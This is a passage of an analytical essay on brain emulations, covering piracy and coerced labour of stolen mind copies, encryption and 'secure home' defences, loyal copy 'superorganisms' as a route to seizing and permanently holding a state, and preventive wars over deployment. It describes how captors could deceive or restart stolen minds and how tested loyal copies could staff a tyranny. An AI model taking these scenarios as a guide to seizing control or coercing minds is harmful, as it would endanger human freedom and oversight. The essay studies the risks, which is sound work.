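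Hanson answered with the example of John Smith, an emulation who needs 10,000 workers. If hardware costs $1 a year per worker and the legal wage is $100, John pays $1 million a year. If he secretly uses copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding them. The copies presumably won't complain, so the police might have to inspect every computer that could run them efficiently. Hanson added that a wage law would need global governance, and Hughes agreed on this point.

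Hanson's example is persuasive against a wage a hundred times the running cost, but much less persuasive against the 30 per cent rule. That rule would raise the hardware cost of John's workforce from $10,000 to about $14,300 a year. Breaking it would save him about $4,300 a year, minus the cost of keeping it secret.

Short-lived copies are a bigger problem for Hughes. Nadia's copy would never reach a limit of 50 hours a week, because it lives for only eight hours. Under the 30 per cent rule, it would get two hours and 24 minutes to itself before the employer deleted it.

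## Stolen copies and hidden forced labour

A thief could copy an emulation's data and leave without anyone noticing, whereas if a host refuses to release an emulation, its friends know where it is. Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves in secret. He compared this to the illegal copying of software.

A pirated copy is one that somebody makes or runs without the consent of the emulation it came from. Piracy is harder to notice than kidnapping because the original keeps going to work, so no one seems to be missing and other people don't look for the copy.

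### One leak is enough

An emulation has to protect every snapshot of itself for as long as the snapshot exists, while a thief needs only one. Suppose it keeps ten snapshots in separate places, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in 50 years is

1 − 0.99^(10 × 50) ≈ 0.993

or about 99 per cent. The 1 per cent is illustrative, since nobody has ever had to guard such data. With a single snapshot, the chance would be about 40 per cent. To keep the risk from all ten below 1 per cent, the emulation would have to get the yearly chance for each one down to about 1 in 50,000.

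If all ten backups were in the same vault and could only leak together, the chance of a leak would also be about 40 per cent, but one fire could destroy them all. Keeping backups in several places protects against loss but makes theft more likely. An emulation that fears slavery more than death should therefore keep very few backups.

Deleting old snapshots reduces the risk of future theft, but it can't recover copies that have already leaked, and an emulation can't easily check that a host has deleted its snapshots as promised. A thief can store a snapshot for decades and wait for hardware to get cheaper. By then the emulation's skills may be out of date, which makes it less valuable as a worker but doesn't deter a thief who wants to abuse it.

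### What a thief saves

Hanson argues that low wages make slavery unprofitable, but stolen copies are an important exception. Copy families would charge extra to recover the cost of training, but a thief gets the training for free.

Shulman raises the same problem for anyone who pays for experiments to make emulations more productive. He thinks the incentive for piracy would be unprecedented, because emulated labour would be a much larger part of a business's costs than any software is today. Patents and copyrights might help, but he expects great ethical and practical difficulties.

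The calculation below is inferred from these premises, not taken from Hanson or Shulman, and its numbers are illustrative. Training an accountant costs 300,000. The family spreads this over the combined years its copies will work before the training goes out of date, and adds the yearly share to each copy's running cost of 10 a year. A thief pays 18 a year for a pirated copy: 10 to run it, 5 to monitor and punish it, and 3 to keep it hidden. As before, q is a coerced emulation's output as a fraction of a free one's.

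| Years of work sharing the training cost | Training charge per year of work | Price of a year's work | Thief's yearly gain if q = 0.7 | Thief's yearly gain if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 | 11 | −10.3 | −7 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 20 | −4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 22 |

Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within a factor of four of the running cost, so the bottom row is about as high as prices should go. Piracy would therefore pay best in specialised trades, where few copies share the cost of training. A thief with 1,000 copies in the bottom row could make 10,000 to 22,000 a year, but these markets are small, and running many more copies would drive the price down.

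Piracy could also make further piracy more profitable. If pirates took half the work in the middle row, the family could spread the training cost over only 15,000 years of work. It would have to raise its price from 20 to 30, and a thief could then profit from any copy with a q above 0.6, instead of 0.9. If customers wouldn't pay the higher price, the family would have no reason to train the next accountant.

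Selling a stolen copy's work would be harder than selling stolen software. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 families, each known by a single name, so a client who met a suspiciously cheap accountant might recognise her. The thief would do better to sell finished accounts or code through a front company.

Some thieves could profit from what a stolen copy knows without selling its work. Hanson lists exposed secrets among the reasons to fear mind theft, along with torture, slavery and lost investments. A copy of a bank's head of security knows every password she knew when she made the snapshot. A thief might extract them in one evening on one computer, so this kind of theft could be profitable however low wages are.

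### How a captor could use a stolen mind

A pirated copy does not remember the theft. Its last memory may be of a routine backup, and it wakes up wherever the captor chooses. The captor could tell it that there has been an accident, that its family has restored it and that it has work to catch up on. If it believes this, it will probably work about as well as a free emulation, so the last column of the table applies.

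Deceiving a stolen copy would also cost money. Its colleagues would have to be people to be convincing, and Hanson thinks intelligent characters would usually be too expensive to include in a virtual world. A captor could save money by giving the copy solitary work or by surrounding it with other captives who had been told the same story.

If the copy became suspicious, the captor could restart it with another story. If the captor hurt and then deleted it, anyone who searched the computer afterwards might find only a set of accounts.

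An emulation could prepare for this by agreeing on a passphrase that its friends would say whenever they woke it. But a captor could force the phrase out of the copy in one run and say it at the start of the next. Digital signatures are better, because the copy doesn't know its friends' signing keys, so it can't reveal them. However, the captor controls the computer that checks the signature and can make it report that a forgery is genuine.

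The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, depicts a future like this in the form of an encyclopedia article about the first scan of a human brain that anyone can run. Miguel Acevedo agreed to be scanned, but copies spread without his permission, and the courts rule that he has no right to control them. Users have found by trial and error that the scan cooperates best when told that the year is 2033. An earlier date makes it wonder why its surroundings are so advanced, and a much later one makes it ask too many questions.

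qntm later wrote an essay called "'Lena' isn't about uploading". A MetaFilter user who shared it in *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) remarked that readers there had discussed hypothetical uploading at length and barely mentioned what the story said about the present. So "Lena" isn't evidence about emulations, and qntm didn't mean it as a forecast. It does illustrate that the captor needn't be a criminal. In the story, the law lets anyone do what a thief would have had to do in secret.

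### Encrypted snapshots and split keys

Encrypting a snapshot takes little computation and would stop someone who steals only the disk from running it. But an emulation has to run eventually. As Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* (2026) explains, ordinary processors work on decrypted data, which exposes it to attack. Whoever controls the machine could therefore copy the emulation while it runs. A thief could also keep an encrypted snapshot until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher.

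To make the key harder to steal, its owner could split it among five holders so that any three could reconstruct it together. Suppose each holder's part has a 1 per cent chance of leaking per year. If the parts stay the same for 50 years, the chance that at least three leak is about 31 per cent. If the holders replace their parts every year, and old parts don't work with new ones, a thief has to get three in the same year. The chance of that within 50 years is about 1 in 2,000.

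This assumes that the holders delete their old parts and don't conspire. Five strangers would have a reason to conspire if their parts together unlocked a snapshot they could run as a million unpaid workers. A split key also protects the snapshot only until someone reassembles the key to run it.

Several companies could run an emulation jointly, with each holding a share of its data that is unreadable on its own. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that such systems depend on the participants not colluding. They also need many rounds of messages between the machines, which would be a serious problem for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed.

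### Running a mind on someone else's machine

A tamper-resistant chip could decrypt and run the emulation inside a casing that even the machine's owner couldn't open. The blog post *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* notes that attackers have broken many such designs. It suggests that publicly documented chips from various manufacturers, inspected and wrapped in shielding, might deter all but the most dedicated attackers. But the chance to enslave a million skilled workers might attract such attackers.

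In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), Paul Christiano proposed using only a small amount of trusted hardware to give an emulation a secure virtual home. There, the emulation would control everything it sees and hears, decide which messages to accept, and be able to pause itself for as long as it likes. A captor could send it messages or switch it off, but couldn't directly cause it pain. In the earlier bargaining example, the emulation's fallback would rise from −50 to at least 0.

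A small program called a controller would guard the home. At each step, it would check the signature on the emulation's saved state, decrypt the state, advance it using the latest message from outside, then encrypt and sign the result. The controller has to contain the key, so Christiano would hide the key with indistinguishability obfuscation, which roughly means rewriting a program so that others can run it but can't find out how it works. He estimates that this would slow a program by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. At ten billion, one second of experience would take over 300 years if the whole emulation were obfuscated, so he would obfuscate only the controller and encrypt the rest.

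That would still let a captor rewind the emulation and try a billion messages until one got the response the captor wanted. To prevent this, a trusted chip would number each message, sign the message and number together, and add one to its counter. The controller would accept only the next number in the sequence. A captor who restored yesterday's state and sent it a different message would need a signature with yesterday's number, which the chip could no longer produce. To copy itself deliberately, the emulation would have to tie the copy to a second trusted chip.

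Christiano also describes a version that needs only simple devices, each holding two secrets and able to reveal just one. For each message, the controller would calculate a 100-bit string that determines which secret each of 100 devices must reveal. A different message would give a different string, so at least one device would also have to reveal its other secret, which it cannot do. However, each message uses up 100 devices.

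Christiano acknowledges that someone might break the cryptography or find a bug in the home's software, and that a captor might talk the emulation into giving away its own code. Any snapshot taken before the emulation moved into its home would also remain unprotected. This problem would be worst for the first people scanned, whose earliest snapshots would probably date from a time when few people took precautions.

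### The cost of computing on encrypted data

Christiano's plan relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only someone with the key can read the result. According to *FHECore* (2026), this makes even simple functions 100 to 100,000 times slower. *WHET* (2026) describes a neural network that takes a fraction of a second on ordinary processors but up to 1,447 seconds under encryption, over 30,000 times as long.

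Engineers are quickly making encrypted computing faster. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on 128 encrypted tokens (words or parts of words) in 366.4 seconds, using one Nvidia H100 graphics chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports doing a similar job in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one H100 takes well under a second. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel's experimental Heracles chip does the arithmetic for encrypted computing 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor.

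Emulations would be harder to protect than these language models. Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's text but leave the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, readable by the server. An emulation's closest equivalent to weights is the strengths of its synapses, so a server that could read those strengths could copy the person. Encrypting them as well would slow the calculation further, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Fan and colleagues also assume the server may try to spy on users but otherwise follows the rules, and a kidnapper wouldn't follow them.

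A brain model's size would be another problem. In *Rosemary*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that leading systems for encrypted computing spend 71 to 85 per cent of their time moving data between storage and processors. They propose doing some of the work inside the storage devices, and report that their design is 3.7 times faster on average than earlier specialised hardware.

In 2021 Christiano guessed that homomorphic encryption would eventually slow computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With other techniques, he wouldn't be surprised if the whole scheme ended up only twice as slow as an unprotected emulation, but he also considered a slowdown of 10 or 10,000 times plausible.

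If protection slowed an emulation by a factor of 1,000, running it at human speed would cost 10,000 a year instead of 10. An emulation with 10 a year to spend could afford protection if it ran at a thousandth of human speed. This might suit a retired emulation, but one with a job couldn't keep up.

Even a twofold slowdown might be too expensive for most workers. It would raise the running cost to 20, while emulations willing to go unprotected could charge 11 for the same work. Their families might not insist on protection either. In the middle row of the table, protecting 30,000 years of work at an extra 10 a year would cost 300,000, as much as the training it was meant to protect. Christiano expects the scheme to remain too expensive for most digital people, and hopes they can feel secure for other reasons.

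### Self-destructing skulls

In 1994 Hanson suggested a simpler defence. Emulations might prefer to live in physical bodies, with "skulls" that destroy the brain inside if somebody opens them or gives a command. A thief would then have to take the whole body, which someone would probably notice, and might still end up with nothing.

The skull could also go off by accident. This would kill an emulation that had no backup, but a backup is another copy that thieves could steal. Emulations that see deletion as losing a day's memories would mind a false alarm less, but only if they kept a recent snapshot. Anyone who learned the command could use it for blackmail.

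Hanson added that without strong cryptography, emulations might be wary of travelling as data. But he expects a typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed, so an hour's drive across a city would feel like six weeks. An emulation that also refused to be copied would have to recover the whole cost of its training from its own wages. Competition would therefore favour emulations that accepted the risks of travelling as data and being copied.

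### Encryption can hide captives too

Captors could use the same technology. Hanson mentioned in 1994 that people might use cryptography to hide illegal copying even from a world government. A captor could run pirated copies under homomorphic encryption on ordinary rented servers without the servers' owner finding out that there were people on them.

At present slowdowns, this would cost far more than the captives could earn. Captors would do better to use their own hidden computers or steal computing power, though such theft could also lead to war. But if the slowdown fell to a factor of two, the captor's yearly cost in the bottom row of the table would rise only from 18 to 28. A pirated copy that worked as well as a free one would still earn the captor a profit of 12 a year, and a state that inspected the server would find only encrypted data.

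## Groups of loyal copies as a political power

A thief has to deceive or frighten a stolen copy into working, but copies that share the goals of the person running them work willingly. Shulman used the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members accept being deleted for the group's aims. In an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), he compared superorganisms to social insects and to the cells of a body. He argued that superorganisms would be productive enough to crowd out other emulations and coordinated enough to run a state.

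### Saving a worker at her best

People get tired, distracted and bored, and they sleep. Shulman's first step is to save an emulation's state regularly and find the snapshot from when it was working best. For each short job, the group starts a copy from that snapshot and deletes it afterward, which frees the hardware for another fresh copy. If the job needs background knowledge, one copy does the reading, and the group takes a snapshot of that copy to use for the rest of the work. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

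An emulation that averages 70 per cent of its best output over an eight-hour shift and then rests for sixteen hours does the equivalent of 5.6 hours of its best work a day. One-hour copies working at their best around the clock on the same hardware would do 24 hours' worth, over four times as much. However, Hanson already expects most workers to be short-lived, and three eight-hour copies run in a row would do 16.8 hours' worth, leaving the one-hour copies 43 per cent ahead. If every copy also spends its first 15 minutes hearing its instructions, the one-hour copies are only about 11 per cent ahead.

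Shulman expects more from training, because its gains accumulate. The group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. A self-interested emulation would hesitate to enter a trial that only one copy in a thousand survives. The group could also alter the copies' software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some of the helpful ones would work only on one person's brain, so rivals couldn't use them.

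The third step is to make copies whose loyalty the group can trust. Testers would put copies through psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly. Once satisfied, they could start any number of copies with the motives they had tested. Experience would gradually change those motives, so each copy would work for a limited time and then let a fresh one replace it.

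Shulman thinks some people today have values that would lead them to accept this. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. He notes that the survey didn't ask about a person's other copies. A soldier willing to die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Someone who cares only about her own successors also has a reason to make them care about each other, because if she creates two and values them equally, she won't want either to put itself first.

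A reader at Overcoming Bias pointed out that having the same values isn't enough to unite copies. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, a million copies have a million different aims. The reader thought that copies would need to value the group's needs, as a particular chain of command defines them, above their own lives. This would give enormous power to whoever was at the top of that chain.

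### How a small lead could become control of a state

When wages barely cover running costs, a superorganism that gets slightly more work out of the same hardware can keep adding copies until ordinary emulations can't pay their rent, just as emulations that accepted pain could undercut those that refused it. Shulman thinks superorganisms could easily become the great majority in an unregulated market. If one group grew by 10 per cent a month relative to everyone else, it would go from 1 per cent of emulations to a majority in about four years, provided its rivals didn't adopt the same methods.

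A majority of the population wouldn't necessarily own much, since nearly all its earnings would go on hardware. Shulman also describes how a superorganism could get rich by limiting its numbers and charging more than its running cost. An ordinary copy family that tried this would have to stop its members from undercutting each other, whereas a superorganism's members wouldn't want to undercut each other. But a superorganism can't both flood a trade with copies and keep them scarce, so it would have to choose between numbers and profits.

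A country could ban these methods. Shulman replies that a country without a ban might grow so fast that it could disarm the others, or that they would drop their bans to keep up. He assumes that economies might double in weeks. If they doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's more cautious model, other countries would have years to respond.

Political control does not require a majority of the population. Whoever held one tested snapshot could staff an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of it. All the officers would start with the motives the testers had found, and none would serve long enough to lose them. Shulman suggests that there could be one such copy to watch each of the other residents. In the earlier lawyer example, with 100 × N0 emulations earning 10 each, that many watchers would cost another 1,000 × N0 to run. That is as much as the owners of everything else make,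 so a government would probably use fewer.

Shulman says such a force could ban weapons of mass destruction, limit copying, defend a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Which of these it did would depend on whom the testers chose to copy. If a government orders an army of different people to fire on protesters, some might obey and others refuse, and the government can't be sure beforehand how many will obey. Copies in the same situation will probably all do the same thing, and the government may already have tested what that is. A dictator would choose a snapshot that fires, while the framers of a constitution could choose one that refuses.

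### Tyranny without a succession problem

Shulman cites Caplan on the danger of permanent tyranny. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Caplan argues that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because of who inherited power, not because their systems were unworkable. Stalin and Mao held power very securely until they died, even while millions starved. Then Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed. According to Caplan, the real threat to these regimes was closet sceptics within the party, especially officials who had seen how much better people lived elsewhere. A regime could cut itself off from the outside world, but then it would fall behind its rivals.

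Caplan lists technologies that could solve this problem. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep sceptics out of the party, and life extension might make succession unnecessary. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. Emulation isn't on his list, but it could serve the same purposes. An emulated ruler wouldn't age, and officials who served for a day at a time would have little time to become sceptics.

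Caplan considers better surveillance much less important, because after Stalin's death jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear. If he is right, a tyrant would need far fewer than one watcher per resident, and the greater danger in Shulman's scenario is the supply of officials who never lose faith.

Keeping the ruler from changing would be harder. A ruler restored from the same snapshot every week would remember nothing since the snapshot, so whoever wrote the weekly briefing would decide what she knew of later events. Whoever controlled the computer could also restore someone else. A ruler who kept her memories would avoid the first problem, but she might change her mind about the regime over a few centuries.

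Caplan guessed that a world totalitarian government had a 5 per cent chance of emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits these numbers involve a lot of guesswork, but they show how much he relies on rival countries to prevent lasting tyranny.

Caplan and Bostrom also disagreed about how a world government might come about. Bostrom suggested that a country with a technological breakthrough could subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would keep the country from holding on to its secret for long enough. Shulman's scenario overcomes this objection only if superorganisms grow much faster than others learn how to make them.

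Shulman sees advantages in a singleton, which could prevent competition from eliminating most of what people value. He suggests that superorganisms might form one by agreement, using joint inspection teams. But Caplan warned at Econlib (2008) that turning to world government to handle global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat.

### Why retaliation might not deter an attack

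Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first completely destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants are self-concerned individuals, each has a strong reason not to attack, because each faces a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism already deletes and replaces its members every day, and it could replace the dead as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. Shulman therefore says that losing 90 per cent of its members would be no worse for it than its normal routine.

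Deterrence works by threatening something the attacker wants to keep. The superorganism doesn't mind losing particular members, but it does need hardware to run their replacements. If retaliation also destroys 90 per cent of that hardware, the superorganism has to double what is left about 3.3 times to recover. The table uses the doubling times from Hanson's book and from his model with and without machine intelligence.

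| Doubling time of the economy | Time to recover from a 90 per cent loss |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.3 months |
| 18 months | 5 years |
| 16 years | 53 years |

These figures assume that the surviving economy can still grow at its old rate, but it might not if retaliation has destroyed all the chip factories. A strike that completely destroys the other side also leaves little to capture apart from land and raw materials. A third country could attack while the winner is still weak. Shulman's example is therefore most convincing when there are only two powers and hardware is quick to rebuild.

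The superorganism also needs at least one of its snapshots to survive the war. It could hide hundreds cheaply, though each is another that an enemy might steal. Suppose it cares only about how much it will eventually control, and that winning would double this. It then gains on average by attacking if the chance that retaliation permanently destroys it is below one half. Killing 90 or even 99 per cent of its members would not deter it as long as it could recover.

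A superorganism with other aims might be easier to deter. If it existed to protect a city or the biological humans who founded it, an enemy could threaten to destroy them. The hardest group to deter would be one that cared only about its own expansion.

Shulman's contrast between superorganisms and ordinary people is also less sharp than it looks. A leader in a bunker can start a war that she expects to survive even if most of her people don't. Ordinary emulations with hidden snapshots might also see a 90 per cent chance of deletion as a 90 per cent chance of losing a day's memories. But if nine-tenths of the hardware were gone, most of them would have to wait in storage, and each would care who was restored first, which a superorganism's members would not.

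### Hanson's reply

In a reply at Overcoming Bias, Hanson interprets Shulman as making two arguments. The general one is that evolution leads to superorganisms because coordination brings huge gains and values are easy to share. The more specific one is that emulations make sharing values especially easy.

Hanson questions the general argument because he doubts that a mind's values can be copied into every part of a large system as easily as a small file. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. This would explain why successful organisations share values more within a team or firm than across a nation. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination, since two rescuers who both want to save everyone may search the same room. Even if it were worthwhile to share values more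 widely than people do now, Hanson thinks this would only make groups somewhat larger, not as large as the world.

He responds to the specific argument by objecting that a group limited to brief copies of one central emulation will innovate much less. The group could let copies stay in their jobs and learn, but it may have no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. The copy that is best on average across all jobs may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

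Hanson also expects greater loyalty to reduce something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams. But evolution never had to produce people willing to be replaced by their own copies, so we can infer little from it about how much ability would be lost by selecting for that willingness. Even a modest loss could be decisive. In the earlier example, choosing from only the most docile thousand of a million candidates reduced output by about 16 per cent. If requiring loyalty reduced output as much, the loss would more than cancel an 11 per cent lead from using fresh copies.

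Hanson would rely on property rights, contracts and trade instead of shared values, since these already coordinate strangers with very different aims. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort. He concedes that all the workers in a trade might be copies of one intensely trained emulation and would therefore coordinate a bit better.

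In a later post, Overcoming Bias argues that organisations would be wary of groups of copies. Modern firms, cities and nations give up the extra cooperation of strong family clans to gain flexibility and specialisation. Copies have even stronger reasons to cooperate than relatives do, so an organisation that relied on them might suffer even more than one that relied on clans.

Hanson's reply is persuasive about ordinary business, where a group that coordinates slightly better than its competitors may earn only slightly more. But in a coup, a slight advantage could decide who controls everything. Property rights and contracts also depend on courts and police. If one lineage staffed the courts and the police, other emulations could keep their property and enforce their contracts only as long as that lineage let them.

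Testing for loyalty would also add the least computing, relative to the work done, in the jobs that matter most for a coup. Suppose it takes 10,000 hours of running copies to establish that a snapshot is loyal. If guards copied from that snapshot work a million eight-hour shifts, testing adds about 0.1 per cent to the hardware they use. A weapons designer has to keep learning, so each new snapshot might go out of date after only forty shifts. Testing every one would then take over 30 times as many hours as the design work. A ruler could use tested copies as guards and hire designers on ordinary contracts, so Shulman's political argument doesn't depend on superorganisms taking over the economy.

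### Could copies pool what they learn?

Hanson's objection about merging might not always hold. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) discusses how two or more minds could become one. If both ran on the same computer, connecting neurons across the two brains might be essentially the same as connecting neurons within one brain. Between 200 and 250 million fibres link the two halves of a human brain, and Sotala and Valpola expect that merging two people would take at least millions of connections. The minds might also need time to learn what each other's signals meant. For a brain joined to an artificial extension, Sotala and Valpola expect this learning to take at least days, and more likely months or years. At a thousand times human speed, a year of learning would take less than nine hours.

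An economist who merged with a physicist could notice links between the two subjects that neither would have known to ask about. Similarly, the specialised copies in a superorganism might pool their skills every evening. Sotala and Valpola add that merging could stop members of a group from leaving the work to others, and could assure each mind that the other was committed to their common goal. Minds with different goals might also merge to form an alliance. For example, one that wanted to protect Finland's economy and one that wanted to protect Sweden's could become a single mind that protected both, so neither could betray the other.

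It is unclear whether knowledge can move between minds without values moving too. If it can, a superorganism could let its copies specialise and still keep the motives it had tested. If it can't, merging minds would bring back the changes in values that restarting copies was meant to prevent, and testers would have to test the merged mind from scratch. For example, two minds that both wanted communism might discover after merging that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also create a flawed mind to join the group and damage it.

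Superorganisms would be well placed to find out whether merging works, because they could try many ways of merging copies and delete the failures. Sotala and Valpola draw on Shulman for this point, and expect that minds willing to undergo such experiments could gain a considerable advantage. They also think competition might favour minds that don't care about keeping a separate identity. Merging is far more speculative than copying, because nobody knows whether a merged mind would be sane.

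Until copies can merge, a group could restart several specialists together. Hanson expects that emulations will usually be copied in whole teams. A saved team of a commander, an engineer and an interrogator could work together as soon as it was restarted, without any of them knowing how to do the others' jobs. But the members would usually be copies of different people, so testers would need to measure their loyalty to each other as well as to the ruler.

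An army started from one snapshot would also have a weakness that an ordinary army doesn't. An enemy who stole the snapshot could try lies, bribes and forged orders on it until one worked, and then use that one on every soldier. The ruler could guard against this by recruiting from several originals, but would then have to worry whether all the soldiers would obey.

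## How wars involving emulations could start

Emulations could be involved in a war without a superorganism on either side. States could fight to stop a rival from deploying emulations first, humans and emulations could fight over who owns what, and emulations could fight each other for hardware.

In 1994 Hanson saw no clear military implications in emulations, apart from the general risks of change and its speed. He considered soldiers with backups just another case of cheaper labour. He counted among the fundamental military issues whether attack costs less than defence and how fast a country can arm compared with how fast its economy grows, but we can infer little about either from cheaper labour.

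In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) looked for predictable features of the technology that could make it catastrophic, and for policies that could make it safer. They concluded that the danger probably depends on computer security and on the order in which researchers solve the remaining problems.

### States racing to deploy emulations

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. One has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year and would lose 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to it. But its rival is about to deploy emulations, which will cut the first state's chance of winning to 10 per cent by next year and make war worth nothing to it. The rival could promise to hand over 40 next year, but by then it would have no reason to keep the promise. The weakening state therefore has a reason to attack now, even though both would do better to share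 the 100 peacefully.

If the same change takes eight years, the weakening state's chance falls by only 5 points a year, and the rival can make up for a year's loss immediately with a trade deal or a shipment of chips. The weakening state also has eight years to develop its own emulations. The numbers are illustrative, but political scientists use this reasoning to explain preventive wars in general.

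It also helps explain why Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner. Computers would be slower then, so its impact would be more gradual.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 possible futures in which emulation arrives once three things are ready: affordable hardware, scanning, and the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

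If hardware is the last technology to be ready, a million dollars pays for between a thousandth of an emulation and one whole emulation, so a state that spent $10 billion would start with between 10 and 10,000 of them. If hardware prices halved every two years, it would take about 20 years to go from 10 to 10,000 on the same budget. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, the hardware may have been ready for decades. A million dollars might then run 1,000 emulations, and the same state could run ten million as soon as the breakthrough came. In some of Sandberg's cases, the number would be far higher.

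Sandberg adds that if a shortage of hardware were holding back human emulation, there would be plenty of warning, because researchers would be running emulated animals before they had enough hardware to emulate a human. A breakthrough in neuroscience, however, could come suddenly, perhaps after a long period of little apparent progress.

An early date wouldn't guarantee a gradual change, though. In Sandberg's model, the cases in which hardware came last tended to be later. If emulation comes early because brains are easy to model, there may already be more than enough hardware. The argument for going sooner still holds if neuroscience is the last thing needed, however hard brains are to model. Finishing it ten years earlier would then mean ten years less hardware progress. With prices halving every two years, the same money would run 32 times fewer emulations at the start. But this is an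 argument for speeding up neuroscience and scanning, not chips.

Sandberg warns that his results largely reflect his own guesses. When he used different data on computer prices, hardware came last in only 32 per cent of cases and neuroscience in 51 per cent.

Hanson agrees that delay would make the change more sudden, and so more likely to cause military trouble. He also expects that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop emulation whatever the others did. A ban would then favour countries that ignored it, as would a limit on copying.

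Others would rather slow down research. The *Scientific American* opinion piece *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues for holding off on neuroscience and imaging research until people better understand whether uploading is a good idea, though it concedes that both fields do a lot of good. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would have to produce partial emulations before whole ones, and that the partial ones would give AI researchers dangerous capabilities.

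Developing emulations sooner would give governments less time to prepare before the first one but more time to adjust afterwards, because computers would be slower. The time afterwards is probably worth more, since governments rarely prepare for a technology that doesn't exist yet. But that is a judgement about politicians, and slower computers don't help if a partial emulation has already led to something worse.

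Governments could still change the order. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on brain emulation, so one determined country could transform the field.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer if researchers scan brains before they fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They consider this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. One plausible reason is that scanning and modelling are largely separate problems, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out. If scanning comes first, laboratories in several countries could store scans for years until somebody works out how to run them, and then emulations of many different people could start at once. If the model comes first, whoever scans the first brain could fill the available computers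 with copies of that person. Sandberg likewise expects that a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations if scanning comes last.

If many brains are scanned before neuroscience is advanced enough to emulate them, the first emulations could come from a wide range of people, which makes it less likely that one family or state starts alone. But the hardware would probably be ready by then too, which makes gradual change less likely and gives the least warning. Five rival powers could each acquire millions of emulations in the same month. There might not be many stored scans, though, because scanning a human brain is likely to remain a large physical undertaking.

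### A hundred days for every day of diplomacy

Suppose one side's government consists of emulations running at 100 times human speed, while the other's consists of ordinary humans. For each day the humans spend on diplomacy, the emulations have 100 days to think.

| Event | Calendar time | Time experienced at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A missile flies from one continent to another | 30 minutes | 2 days |
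| The human government replies to a proposal | 1 day | 100 days |
| A cargo ship crosses an ocean | 2 weeks | Almost 4 years |
| Builders finish a chip factory | 3 years | 300 years |

In the Cuban missile crisis, thirteen days passed between President Kennedy's first briefing on the missiles and the Soviet Union's announcement that it would remove them. For an emulation running at 100 times human speed, that would have been over three and a half years. If a human president sleeps for eight hours before answering a proposal, emulations on the other side get another month to find the weak points in her position. A government that knows this might let its own emulations or automatic systems make the decisions, or attack before the crisis develops.

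Faster thinking would not speed up factories, ships or missiles. Emulations could design a new submarine over a weekend, but would then wait what felt like centuries for a shipyard to build it. Hanson expected that running much faster than humans might not be worth the hardware cost while most physical processes still ran at human speed. Smaller bodies would help with some tasks. He calculated that an emulation with a body about 7 millimetres tall could move about 260 times faster than a human, but an army of such emulations would still need a full-sized ship to cross an ocean.

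If cost is proportional to speed, one emulated analyst running at 100 times human speed costs as much as 100 running at human speed and does the same amount of work. The fast analyst is better only when each step depends on the last, such as when planning how to answer the other side's response to a threat. In a short crisis, speed therefore helps most with planning, deception and finding flaws in the other side's software.

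Fast emulations could also help prevent an accidental war. A human president has less than half an hour to decide whether a missile warning is genuine. A sped-up emulated president would experience that time as up to two days, long enough to question the engineers who built the warning system, although new radar readings would arrive no faster than before.

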